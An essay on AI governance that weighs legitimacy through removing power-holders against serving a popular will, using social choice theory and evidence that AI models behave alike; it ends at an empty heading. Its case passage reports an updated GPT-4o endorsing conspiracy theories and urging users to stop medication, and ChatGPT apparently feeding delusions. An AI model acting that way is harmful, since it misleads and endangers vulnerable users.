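# Contestability and removal as alternatives to serving a popular will in AI governance

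## What does it mean to rest legitimacy on removal rather than a popular will?

Political legitimacy separates rightful power from power that people merely tolerate. Theorists developed the idea for governments, but it now matters for AI too, because AI systems rank speech, filter job applicants and sort benefit claims, and the companies that build them largely decide how they behave. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, already counts this as governing and argues that good performance does not establish anyone's right to set the rules.

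On the removal view, legitimacy requires only that people can remove those who hold power, not that those in power carry out a popular will. A popular will is a single ranking of options, or a single choice, that belongs to the public as a whole. On one alternative view, AI becomes legitimate by doing what the public wants, so developers find out the popular will and build the system to follow it. The American political scientist William Riker gave the removal view its best-known defence in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). His reason came from the mathematics of voting, which shows that a group may have no clear and consistent preferences even when each of its members does.

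### Majority cycles

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide applications for public housing. It can keep the system (K), replace it with a rival company's (R), or switch it off and give the work back to staff (S). A hundred voters rank the options like this:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | K | R | S |
| 33 | R | S | K |
| 33 | S | K | R |

Each group's ranking makes sense. The 34 who put K first like automation and are content with the present system. Those who put R first think that system is so bad that they would rather have no AI than keep it. Those who put S first want staff to do the work, but if they can't have that, they would rather keep the present system than pay for a changeover.

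In pairwise comparisons, K beats R by 67 to 33, because everyone except the R-first voters ranks K above R. R beats S by 67 to 33, because everyone except the S-first voters ranks R above S. S beats K by 66 to 34, because everyone except the K-first voters ranks S above K. These results form a majority cycle, in which every option loses to another. Whichever option the city chooses, about two thirds of its voters would prefer the same alternative to it.

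Holding a vote does not help much. If the council first puts K against R and then puts the winner against S, the city gets S. If it starts with R against S, the city gets K, and if it starts with S against K, the city gets R. So whoever sets the order of the votes picks the outcome, even though no voter changes their mind. K wins a simple count of first choices with 34 votes, although 66 voters would rather switch it off.

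A cycle in this sense is a fact about preferences and doesn't require any change in policy. In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, Ingham (2013) complains that political theorists often confuse it with a cycle in time, where a group adopts one policy after another and returns to the first. Even if the city kept the same system for twenty years, the majority cycle would exist throughout.

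Estimates of how often cycles occur depend on the assumptions made about voters. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) describes early calculations that treated every possible ranking as equally likely, in which case the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of options grows. Later work allowed for ties and for groups of like-minded voters, and found that cycles could be rather rare. Real cases are hard to detect because elections seldom record full rankings. A likely one is Romania's presidential election of 2009, in which Traian Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană in a runoff by 50.33% to 49.66%. Head-to-head polls suggest that a majority preferred Băsescu to Geoană, another preferred Geoană to a third candidate, Crin Antonescu, and a third preferred Antonescu to Băsescu. Warren D. Smith, who analysed the polls, put the probability of at least one cycle above 99%.

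Theory also gives a reason to expect majority cycles on some questions more than others. If the options lie along one line, such as a tax rate, and people like an option less the further it is from their ideal, then some option beats or ties with every other in a majority vote. Ingham stresses that when the options vary along two or more dimensions, the same mild assumption means that such an option almost never exists. How an AI system should behave seems to be a question with several dimensions, such as caution, privacy and price, though the theorem alone doesn't establish how often cycles would occur.

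The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any method that can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If such a method respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options only by how people rank those two, it must let one person dictate the result.

### Riker's liberalism and populism

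Riker used both words in his title, *Liberalism Against Populism*, in unusual ways. By "populism" he meant two claims, that what the people want, as a body, ought to be policy, and that the people are free when their wishes are law. He thought these claims were "empty" rather than wicked, since there may be no such thing as what the people want, and then there would be nothing to obey.

Riker also argued that, even without a cycle, reasonable voting methods can pick different winners from the same ballots. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example with seven voters. Four rank the candidates a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; one ranks them c, b, a. Candidate a is the first choice of a majority, but if a first place earns two points and a second place one, b wins by nine points to eight. Riker concluded that election results are arbitrary. *Can Populism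 Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) explains that "arbitrary" here means that the result depends on the method as well as on the voters, so nobody can present it as the true structure of their preferences. It doesn't mean that the result is random or unpredictable. Politicians can also choose the agenda and voters can vote tactically, and an observer usually can't tell whether they did.

"Liberalism", in Riker's sense, survives all this because it requires only that voters be able to dismiss officials, or as Dowding puts it, to "throw the rascals out". The outcome does not have to mean anything, and voters need not agree on why they want an official gone. Corrupt or oppressive officials are more likely to lose office, and knowing this gives them a reason to behave. Riker described the result as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". In the rest of the sentence, which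 the blogger DBx (2021) reproduces in *Quotation of the Day…* from a book by John Mueller, Riker explains that he settled for this veto because it has at least some potential to prevent tyranny and keep officials responsive. Pierre Lemieux, who reviewed Riker's book for the Cato Institute, connects this view with Friedrich Hayek's 1979 remark that democracy is a "sanitary precaution" against the abuse of power.

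Riker also thought populism dangerous because a ruler who claims to carry out the people's will can use that claim to justify overriding courts, second chambers and elections. Critics reply that a veto exercised at random restrains no one, and that a vote on removal can cycle like any other vote.

### Four powers and three targets

"Popular veto" is a loose phrase, because voters at an election can dismiss the people who passed a law but cannot stop the law before it passes. Ingham mentions Spain, whose government supported the American invasion of Iraq although a large majority of Spaniards opposed it. Spanish voters could not block that decision, though they could remove their government at the next election.

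For AI, the difference is important enough to need separate terms. A veto is the power to stop something before it happens. Contestation means challenging a decision before a body that can change it. An override replaces a decision made by an AI system or its developer with one made by a human or the public. Removal takes a system out of use or ends a person's control of it, with or without a replacement. In the housing example, S is removal alone and R is removal with a replacement.

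People can aim these powers at the AI system itself, at its controllers, or at the officials who regulate both. The controllers are the executives, boards, owners and officials who decide what the system does and whether it runs. A city manager who operates the housing system is therefore a controller, while a minister who writes the rules for such systems is a regulator. In the city, the twelve combinations might look like this:

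| Power | Aimed at the AI system | Aimed at its controllers | Aimed at the regulating officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The council refuses approval before launch | A competition authority blocks a takeover of the supplier | The legislature rejects a nominee for regulator |
| Contestation | A refused applicant appeals to a tribunal | Residents sue the supplier over a change it made | Residents challenge the supplier's licence in court |
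| Override | A housing officer sets aside one of the system's decisions | The council orders the supplier to undo the change | Voters repeal the regulator's rule in a referendum |
| Removal | The city switches the system off or brings in the rival | The supplier's board dismisses its chief executive | Voters turn out the minister |

The public holds only a few of these powers directly. Courts, boards and councils hold the rest, so the public's control depends largely on whether it can get those bodies to act.

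A body or official can hold one of these powers without the others. A council can veto a ten-year contract before signing it, but if the contract has no break clause, the council has no power of removal afterwards. A housing officer who can override the system in a single case may have no say over whether the city keeps using it. Even the override may have little effect in practice because, as *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) points out, officials who formally keep oversight of an AI system may lack the resources to use it or may simply defer to the machine. Removing the system does not help a family it wrongly refused last year unless a tribunal can reopen the case.

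Contestation without removal is probably the most familiar combination. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints from the public to the banks concerned, which have to respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this settles complaints one at a time, and they know of no enforcement or legislation that followed from the complaints taken together. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) describes a similar gap in public-sector AI. When someone successfully contests a decision about them, the policy built into the system stays the same, which is why one of the experts quoted in the paper looked to class actions instead.

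The power to remove or contest one target also may not extend to another. Voters can remove the mayor who bought the housing system and find that the contract is still in force. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its decisions about what users may post, lets people contest those decisions. In Abiri's view, such procedures can help to justify how a company moderates speech, but not why that company and its chief executive should have the power at all.

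People sometimes get an AI system withdrawn without having any power to require it. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on Twitter, and by 29 April OpenAI had restored the earlier version, though it could have chosen not to. Dai and colleagues contrast this episode with Reddit accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to feed, which brought no comparable public action. Those cases were harder to fix, but the researchers suspect it also mattered that scattered personal stories never built up into one visible complaint.

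### Who wants AI to follow a collective will, and who wants it removable

Riker expected technology to make populism more attractive. Ingham recounts Riker's worry about schemes in which citizens would listen to a debate and then vote on statutes by push button. Some current proposals would not require citizens to vote. Revel and Pénigaud describe systems in which language models predict how each person would rate a collective statement. They also describe work that would simulate citizens' assemblies and align powerful AI with the simulated assemblies' decisions.

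In 2023, OpenAI invited proposals for a "democratic process" to decide what rules AI systems should follow. A broadly representative group would deliberate and decide, though the company did not intend the first experiments to be binding. Farrell (2025), in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, objects that nobody authorised such a group to speak for the public, that it does not report back to the public, and that the company can ignore it. Such a panel may provide information about what people think, but it gives them no power over the company.

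There is still a serious case for letting the public set an AI's values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) reconstructs the argument that because reasonable people disagree about values, no developer can prove that the constraints it builds into a system are correct, but a political justification can take the place of that proof if everyone affected has a say in the constraints. The paper also points out that any procedure for giving people a say rests on assumptions that some of them may reject, and that whatever everyone does accept may be too minimal to regulate an AI system.

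They also consider a form of exit that needs no vote. If an AI assistant refuses on principle to buy you meat, it does not coerce you so long as you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop yourself. That seems right about coercion, but your exit is private and leaves the refusing assistant, and the people who set its rules, in place. It is therefore not removal in Riker's sense, which is something a public does to a power-holder.

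Revel and Pénigaud take a position in between. They accept that the collective will is indeterminate, citing Riker among their reasons, but would keep the AI tools that try to describe it, provided that the descriptions guide decisions and are never treated as binding. If one description of the people's will could pass for perfect, those who owned it could silence opponents in the people's name, which is close to Riker's fear about rulers.

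Dai and colleagues come nearest to stating the removal view for AI. They argue that most work on "democratic" AI concerns the stage before release and so treats consent as something the public gives once. They hold that democratic legitimacy also depends on the public's continuing ability to revoke its consent after a system is in use. Their proposal is more modest. People report harms, an administrator pools the reports, and patterns in them lead to action. The administrator may be the developer, which they admit could choose to ignore the findings, so the scheme gives people a way to report harms but no power to revoke consent themselves. Dai and colleagues also keep the idea of a collective will. They hope that pooled reports might help to form a "general will" in Rousseau's sense, which Riker thought nobody could find.

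Others treat contestation or removal as one requirement among several. Abiri wants people to have a "credible second look" at decisions, with impartial review and real remedies, but also wants recognised public institutions to write the rules. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean the belief among the governed that power is rightful, whereas Riker asked what democracy can justify. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* connects the two questions by predicting that people's support for government use of AI falls when they think they cannot challenge AI decisions.

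Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sets the strictest conditions for an AI to hold governing authority. The people it governs must be able to correct it, constrain it or shut it down. Identifiable human institutions must hold that power and be able to use it with the abilities they already have, and the power must work technically as well as exist in law. Rost tests separately for accountability and for contestability, a concept taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, and judges a proposal inadequate if it fails any one test. These checks can fail one at a time in central banks and courts, but Rost expects them to weaken together under an AI far more capable than the people it governs, because they all depend on people being able to follow what the AI is doing.

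## Does the power to remove escape the voting paradoxes?

A majority cycle needs at least three options, and a vote on whether to keep something has only two. Removal therefore avoids the paradox that Riker used against populism if everyone knows what removal will lead to, but in the housing example it could lead to either of two outcomes.

### Keep or remove

Suppose the council asks its hundred voters whether to keep the present AI system, K. The result depends on what would replace K, even though each voter's opinion of K stays the same. K loses by 34 to 66 if removal means switching it off and giving the work back to staff (S), but survives by 67 to 33 if removal means bringing in the rival company's system (R).

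Now suppose the council doesn't tell the voters what would follow removal. The 34 who put K first vote to keep it whatever they expect. The 33 who put R first vote to remove it, because they rank K last. The 33 who put S first rank K second and R last, so they vote for removal if they expect the city to switch the system off, and against it if they expect the rival. If 18 of them expect a switch-off, K is removed by 51 votes to 49, so a rumour about the council's plans could decide the vote.

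The rumour might also be false. If the city votes K out and then holds a second ballot between R and S, R wins 67 to 33, and the city ends up with a system that 67 voters like less than K. S-first voters who foresaw this would have voted to keep K, although it isn't their first choice.

Voters in elections for office often can't vote simply on whether to keep or remove the incumbent. Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, a reply to Riker, gives an example in which 40 of 100 voters rank candidate A first. The other 60 rank A last, with 35 of them ranking C first and 25 ranking B first. If the candidate with the most votes wins, A wins, and Mackie remarks that Margaret Thatcher won in circumstances like these. If A is the incumbent, A stays in office even though a clear majority wants A removed. The 60 could unite behind C, but they would have to agree to do so before the election.

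A runoff between the top two candidates solves that problem, but whether the incumbent stays in office may then depend on which rival reaches the runoff. This probably happened in Romania in 2009. President Băsescu won the runoff, but according to the polling analysis that Kurrild-Klitgaard reports, he would probably have lost to either of two candidates eliminated in the first round. The same analysis gives a probability above 95% that there was a cycle, in which no candidate could have beaten all the others.

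### When any majority can name the replacement

The council could end the ambiguity by letting any majority replace the system in use, provided it names the replacement. But because of the majority cycle, some majority would then replace whichever system the city had.

*The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2008) defines two terms that social choice theorists use to describe this situation. A winning coalition is any group that the rules allow to get its way, here any 51 voters. The core is the set of options that no winning coalition would agree to exchange for another, and in the city it is empty.

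The city still has a housing system when the core is empty, because one of the three options is in use on any given day. If ballots are expensive or infrequent, that option may stay in use for years. Riker never promised a stable choice, and might even have welcomed a rule under which nobody's position is secure. But K's position is insecure for reasons unrelated to how well the company behind it behaves. Removal was supposed to give power-holders a reason to behave, but it doesn't do so here, because the 66 who prefer S would vote K out even if the company had run it faultlessly.

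### Rules that prevent cycles

If the city fixes two options in advance, say K and S, majority rule cannot produce a cycle. It also has a good claim to be the fairest rule available. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for choosing between two options that meets four conditions: it always gives a result, even if that result is a tie; treats all voters alike; treats both options alike; and responds to any gain in support, so that a single extra vote breaks a tie. Weale (1984) cites May's paper in *Social Choice Versus Populism?*, an assessment of Riker's work.

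With two fixed options, voters also have no reason to vote tactically, since nobody can gain by voting against the option they prefer. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible outcomes, any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance must either let one voter dictate the result or sometimes let a voter gain by misreporting their ranking.

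The drawback is that somebody has to choose the two options. In the city, whoever drafts the ballot can remove K by pairing it with S or save it by pairing it with R. Writers disagree about how much this power matters in practice. According to Dowding, Mackie re-examined the dozen or so historical cases in which Riker and his followers thought somebody had successfully manipulated an agenda. Mackie argued that in each case the manipulation either did not happen or the evidence for it is very weak, because professional politicians are too shrewd to fall for it. Dowding considers this Mackie's best argument, but it is less reassuring about a public ballot on an AI supplier, where most voters would not be professional politicians.

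Another way to prevent cycles is to let people name any replacement but to require more than a bare majority for it. The effect in the city depends on the exact threshold:

| Votes needed to replace an option | Options that nobody can replace |
|---|---|
| 51 to 66 | None |
| 67 | K |
| 68 or more | K, R and S |

If removal requires 67 votes, K cannot be removed because only 66 voters would replace it with S, but R and S can each still be replaced. If it requires 68 or more, whichever option is in use stays in use.

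A threshold of 67 would prevent a cycle among three options however the hundred voters ranked them. If a cycle did occur, each of its three steps would have at most 33 opponents, for a total of at most 99, so at least one voter would have supported every step. That voter would have to prefer K to R, R to S and S to K, which no consistent ranking allows. At a threshold of 66 the argument fails, because three groups of 34 opponents are enough to include everybody. In the housing example, the three steps have 33, 33 and 34 opponents, a total of a hundred.

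The Japanese game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura generalised this reasoning in 1979. A voting rule's Nakamura number is the size of the smallest collection of winning coalitions such that no member belongs to all of them. According to his theorem, as stated in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011), the core contains at least one option for every possible set of non-cyclical individual preferences if and only if the number of options is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number.

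For a hundred voters and a bare majority, the Nakamura number is 3, so three options can produce a cycle. A threshold of 67 raises the number to 4, which rules out cycles among three options but not four. If four groups of 25 have suitably rotated rankings, every option loses to some other by 75 to 25, so the city would need a threshold of 76 to rule out such a cycle. With ten options, it would need a threshold of 91. Ingham points out that when there are at least as many options as people, there may be an alternative that everyone but one person prefers to whatever the group chooses. Since designers can vary an AI system's behaviour in many small ways, a ballot that let people name any version of it could easily have dozens of options.

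High thresholds also favour whatever is already in use. At 67, the 34 voters who put K first can stop the other 66 from replacing it with S. But if the city had started with S, the 34 could not have replaced it with K. The outcome therefore depends on which system the city had first, and a council may have bought that system without asking anyone. Kumabe and Mihara prove that a rule giving nobody a veto can guarantee an unbeaten option among three or more only if it allows this kind of deadlock, in which neither a group nor everyone outside it can get its way.

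The remaining way to avoid cycles is to require one particular person's consent to every change. The Nakamura number is then infinite, and no cycle can occur however many options there are, because that person would have to support every step of the cycle.

Suppose the mayor is one of the voters who put R first, and the city can change its system only if 51 voters and the mayor agree. The mayor can't replace K with R directly, because only 33 voters want that. But the mayor can agree to replace K with S, which 66 voters support, and then S with R, which 67 support. The 67 who prefer K to R need the mayor's consent to go back, and they won't get it. Kumabe and Mihara note that a veto-holder is not necessarily a dictator, and the mayor does need a majority for each step, but when preferences cycle, there is always a majority for the next step.

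If the city needed a company's consent to change or replace that company's system, the company would hold a veto of this sort. The arrangement would be stable, but it would defeat the purpose of a power to remove.

### The charge that removal becomes random

Riker could accept all of this if the threat of removal still made officials behave. But in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn argued that if Riker is right about voting, his own liberalism may fare no better than populism. Mackie later made the same objection at length. If results depend on the order of votes, the pairing of options and undetectable manipulation, an official may lose office after governing well or keep it after taking bribes, so the threat of removal gives officials little reason to govern well. Mackie therefore defines Riker's liberalism as a theory that requires only the "random removal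 of elected officials".

Mackie thought this question mattered a great deal. As a graduate student, he asked an acquaintance who knew China well about the student movement for democracy there. The acquaintance replied that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be arbitrary and meaningless, and that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship by the Communist Party. Riker drew no such conclusion, but his main argument for elections over dictatorship is that the power to remove officials restrains them, and that argument fails if it doesn't.

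Ingham illustrates the same difficulty with an invented voting rule. Everyone votes for a candidate, and then somebody rolls a hundred fair dice. The incumbent leaves office only if a challenger has won a majority of the votes and all hundred dice show six. The chance of a hundred sixes is one in 6^100, a number with 78 digits. Removal is possible under this rule, so it satisfies Riker's definition of democracy as he wrote it, but the chance is too small to worry any official. Riker cannot object that the dice leave officials with no incentive to do what the people want, because he holds that there is no such thing as what the people want.

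Ingham then amends the definition on Riker's behalf, so that citizens can remove an incumbent only if the members of any majority can act together to guarantee the incumbent's departure. The new definition excludes the dice. It also excludes two of the ways of avoiding cycles, because with a threshold of 67 a majority of 60 cannot force anyone out, and with a mayoral veto no majority can do so without the mayor. Cycles can occur if every majority in the city is able to install the replacement it prefers.

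Even the amended definition concerns only what a majority could do. It doesn't address the charge of randomness, which is about whether a majority is more likely to act when an official has behaved badly.

### How closely removal must follow conduct

Dowding answers that a result can be arbitrary in Riker's sense and still depend on what officials do. Riker admitted that voters may throw out good politicians in favour of bad ones. But officials still have an incentive to behave well as long as bad conduct makes removal more likely. (Dowding's sentence correlates good conduct with ejection, but that is clearly a slip.) Dowding expects that voters can tell good politicians from bad, at least roughly, and that corrupt politicians will imitate honest ones to keep their jobs.

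How much more likely must removal be? Let V be the value of keeping power, b the gain from some piece of misconduct, and p_good and p_bad the chances of removal after good and bad conduct. An official who behaves well can expect V(1 − p_good). An official who misbehaves can expect V(1 − p_bad), plus b. Good conduct therefore pays only if

V(p_bad − p_good) > b

The threat of removal deters misconduct if the value of keeping power, V, multiplied by the increase in the probability of losing it, exceeds the benefit of misconduct, b. Suppose V is 10, and well-behaved officials lose power with probability 0.4 and badly behaved ones with probability 0.7, a gap of 0.3. Good conduct is then worth 10 × 0.6 = 6. If b is 2, misconduct is worth 10 × 0.3 + 2 = 5, so the official does better to behave. If b is 5, misconduct is worth 8, and the gap would have to exceed 0.5 to deter it.

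In this example honest officials lose power four times in ten, which would look chaotic to an observer, yet the threat of removal still deters the smaller offence. Deterrence depends on the gap between an offender's chance of losing power and an honest official's, so Dowding's reply succeeds against the claim that any large element of chance destroys deterrence. Ingham's dice fail the condition for a different reason, which is that almost nobody loses power under that rule, whatever they have done, so the gap is practically zero.

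Chance removals still weaken deterrence somewhat because they lower V, and officials who expect to lose their position soon anyway have little reason to protect it. Suppose each further term in office is worth 4 and a well-behaved official has a 0.4 chance of removal at the end of every term. An official who survives the next vote can then expect 1/0.4 = 2.5 more terms, worth 10 in total. If the chance of removal after good conduct falls to 0.1, the official can expect ten more terms, worth 40. With the same gap of 0.3 between the chances of removal after bad and good conduct, the expected loss from misconduct rises from 3 to 12, which is enough to deter even the larger offence.

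A result about a well-known model of elections supports the same conclusion. John Ferejohn, one of the two critics from 1986, published the model that year, and *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Gieczewski and Li, 2023) corrects a mistake in it. A voter sees only the outcome, which depends on the politician's effort and on luck, and re-elects the politician if the outcome reaches a target. The politician makes either just enough effort to reach the target or none at all. Making the effort is worthwhile only if the difference between the politician's prospects in office and out of it outweighs the effort. This is the deterrence condition again, with b as the effort saved by slacking and V as the difference in prospects. Removal is therefore a weak deterrent for a politician who expects to return to power soon, or to live just as well without it.

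Gieczewski and Li show that Ferejohn was wrong to conclude that the voter should set the same target at every election. In the cases they solve completely, the voter does best with a target that becomes easier over time, because the prospect of safer terms later makes the politician work harder at the start.

The housing example shows how a ballot can deter misconduct even if its outcome is arbitrary in Riker's sense, because it depends on the pairing as well as on the voters. Suppose that the company behind K is tempted to sell applicants' personal files, and that the sale would turn at least 18 of the 67 voters who now prefer K to R. If the company knows that the ballot will pair K with S, it has no reason to hold back, because it expects to lose whatever it does. If the ballot will pair K with R, the company keeps its contract by behaving and loses it by selling the files. If the company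 thinks the two pairings equally likely, its chance of losing the contract is 0.5 if it behaves (p_good) and 1 if it sells the files (p_bad). With V at 10, the company will then refrain from any misconduct worth less than 5.

The council could even widen the gap to 1 by choosing R when the company has behaved well and S when it has not. But then the council would be judging the company's conduct, and the voters would only be enforcing its judgment.

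A more serious weakness is that Ferejohn's model, as Gieczewski and Li present it, has a single representative voter, so majorities cannot cycle in it. Dowding concedes that when majorities shift or cycle, an official need please only some of the voters. The official may not even have to do much for those voters. Suppose that an official needs 51 of 100 votes and that every voter asks for a favour for their own street. The 49 who get nothing can offer their votes in return for slightly smaller favours. Those they displace can then ask for less still. If this goes on long enough, the official stays in power while doing almost nothing for anybody. Voters can prevent this if they all punish the same conduct, whichever street it harms. To do that they need a shared idea of what bad conduct is, and Riker's critics doubt that he is entitled to assume they have one.

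### Who decides what counts as bad?

Mackie calls a theory of democracy populist, in Riker's sense, if it depends on a systematic connection between the opinion or will of citizens and public policy. Such a connection seems to exist if voters reliably dismiss officials they consider bad. "Bad" must also mean bad by some standard, and if that standard belongs to the public, then the public has a view of its own good. Dowding reports that Mackie takes any correlation between misconduct and removal as support for populism. Dowding says he can't see why, since populism and liberalism are two interpretations of the same elections, not two ways of voting.

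That answer is a little hasty. Dowding describes the removable official as one who does badly "however that is thought of by the electorate", but voters disagree about what counts as doing badly. Ingham argues that because citizens are never unanimous, any account on which elections give officials a reason to do what citizens want presupposes a rule for combining many opinions into one, and Riker's central claim was that no such rule is satisfactory.

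For ordinary questions of performance, Ingham's objection seems correct. Suppose some voters in the city want the system to decide every application within a week, some want a housing officer to read every application, and some want the city to hire no more staff. The city can meet any two of these demands, but not all three. Suppose 34 voters insist on speed and human reading, 33 on human reading and no new staff, and 33 on speed and no new staff. Each voter asks for something possible. But speed has the support of 67 voters, human reading of 67 and no new staff of 66, so a majority will find fault with the system however its controllers run it. If voters punish every failure, good conduct does nothing to lower the risk of removal. Such patterns are called discursive dilemmas, and Ingham mentions that Philip Pettit uses them against Rousseau's model of direct democracy.

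Prohibitions on grave harms are different. A company can refrain from bribing officials, selling applicants' files and falsifying its records all at the same time. And if nearly everyone condemns these acts, a bare majority, a two-thirds majority and most other ways the city could combine people's opinions will give the same result. Similarly, Dowding suggests that Arrow's theorem, which assumes that people might have any rankings, may be less troubling than Riker thought if there are good reasons why people's rankings tend to be alike.

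So Mackie is right that removal restrains nobody unless the public shares some judgements. But these judgements are much less than a popular will in the sense Riker attacked. All hundred voters could agree that a company must not sell applicants' files and still have a majority cycle over K, R and S. Narrow agreement on grave harms is enough to begin to meet the deterrence condition.

People's agreement about what is wrong is limited, however. Riker hoped that the threat of removal would guard against inefficiency as well as oppression, but people who agree that bribery is wrong may disagree about what an efficient housing system would achieve. They may also all condemn discrimination but disagree about whether a system discriminates when it refuses more applicants from one district than from another.

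Carrying out the threat of removal can also leave voters with a replacement they like less. In the model that Gieczewski and Li correct, the replacement is identical to the politician who has just lost office, so the voter loses nothing by being strict. In the city, a voter who ranks S first and is disgusted by the sale of the files may still vote to keep K if the only alternative is R. The harm has to be grave enough to outweigh voters' dislike of the alternatives, so a company with an unpopular rival can do more harm without being removed.

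Agreement that an act is wrong may also fail to help people whom the majority can ignore. Dowding adapts an example of Mackie's about a university reception at which the caterer will serve only one drink. Five guests from the business school want beer, and four theologians don't drink alcohol. Beer wins, and the five have no reason to replace the caterer. Dowding thinks that no voting rule solves this, and that the liberal remedy is to give the theologians special rights. A housing system that wrongly turned down a few applicants every year would have the same problem, because the people it served well could vote to keep it each time.

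## Does removal give the public control if the replacements are alike?

The city in the housing example has real alternatives, since R and S differ from K in ways its voters care about. Ingham imagines a regime without such alternatives, called "class rule". Anyone may run for office, but only members of a privileged class do. They share one idea of good policy, and everyone outside the class rejects important parts of it. The candidates are honest and want office only to enact what they think best. Voters can dismiss any official, but the next one will follow the same policy.

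Class rule satisfies the removal view, even under the stricter definition that excludes the hundred dice, because elections are free and any majority can force an incumbent out. Yet a policy that almost everyone outside the class hates could survive every election. The threat of removal fails the deterrence condition because these officials lose almost nothing by leaving if their successors will continue their work. Ingham compares such voters to slaves who can choose their masters but are still enslaved.

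### The taxi passenger

A taxi passenger doesn't drive, and the driver could go anywhere, but the passenger still controls the destination if the driver would go wherever the passenger wanted. Class rule is like a town where every taxi goes to the airport, whatever the passenger wants. The passenger can get out and hail another taxi, but this doesn't give them control over the destination, because the next one will go to the airport too.

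This kind of control requires the passenger to want to go somewhere in particular. Suppose a passenger prefers the station to the airport, the airport to the museum, and the museum to the station. The driver then has no consistent wish to respond to. If the same person were driving, they might go round in circles, but they would still be in control of the car.

Ingham argues that citizens who only elect officials are like passengers, while citizens who vote on laws themselves are like drivers. In an assembly of all citizens, the rules alone give any majority the power to pass or block a law, whether or not the results reflect a popular will.

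Riker's argument therefore has nearly the opposite effect from the one he intended, which was to discredit referendums and citizens' juries along with the popular will. A common defence of leaving decisions to officials is that they can do what the people want more cheaply or with better information. Riker can't use that defence if there is no such thing as what the people want. Direct votes don't need it, so the case for them grows stronger without a popular will. A ballot on K, R and S would give the city's voters some control over the housing system even though their preferences cycle, and local votes on data centres give residents similar control.

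Ingham doesn't claim that direct control produces good policy, or even that it is always desirable. Whoever sets the order of the city's ballots can still pick the outcome, so the contrast with elections is less sharp than it looks. Voters have full control only if they also set the agenda.

### Replies to the class-rule example

The best reply on Riker's behalf is probably that class rule lasts only as long as nobody else runs, since anyone may stand and an outsider with a popular policy could win. But this reply works only if outsiders can enter the race in practice as well as in law. The removal view therefore also requires that people can get a replacement that differs on the matter they object to. This requirement doesn't bring back the popular will, because anyone can check whether two candidates differ over a war without knowing how the public as a whole ranks them.

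Removal has some use even when every candidate has the same policy. Candidates from one class can agree about taxes but differ in honesty, so voters could replace an official who takes bribes with one who doesn't. That protects voters against some of the grave harms that nearly everyone condemns, though not against the policy the candidates share.

Ingham's later work softens the conclusion about elections. *Social Choice and Popular Control* presents a formal theory in which majorities can control an incumbent even when the core is empty, and *Rule by Multiple Majorities* argues that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time. The taxi example suggests how this might work. Control depends on what the driver would do if asked, so several groups could each control officials who would give way to whichever group pressed its demand. This kind of control doesn't require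 a single public will, but it fails under class rule because officials respond to nobody outside their class.

### How alike are AI models?

A customer, agency or country can drop an AI developer, but whether this gives it any control depends on how the other developers' models behave.

The best-known evidence that different models behave alike comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek's V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from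 the United States.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

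A comparison with people is more informative. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and compared the results with human answers to the same prompts:

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
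| Two different people | 0.657 |

On this scale, switching models closes about half the gap between asking one model twice and asking two people. The exact size of the difference between models and people is uncertain, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones and the researchers checked the effect of length only for the same-model figure.

Someone who drops a developer over its values will care more about the choices its models make than about their metaphors. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each option expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. They gave the questions to five American and five Chinese models and recorded how often each model chose each value. These frequencies correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 between every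 pair of models. Between pairs of the 47 people who answered a sample of the questions, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) also found similarities across models, in 29,134 choices by ten models from nine providers. Of five moral concerns, sanctity scored lowest in every model and authority scored highest in eight.

A profile is an average, though, and two models with the same profile could still disagree about many particular dilemmas. Each person also answered far fewer questions than most of the models did, so chance affected the human profiles more. But the average profile of the 47 people correlated with the average profile of the models at 0.99. The models seem to resemble the average person, so somebody whose values are far from the average may not find a better match by switching, even to a model from another country.

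### Where developers differ

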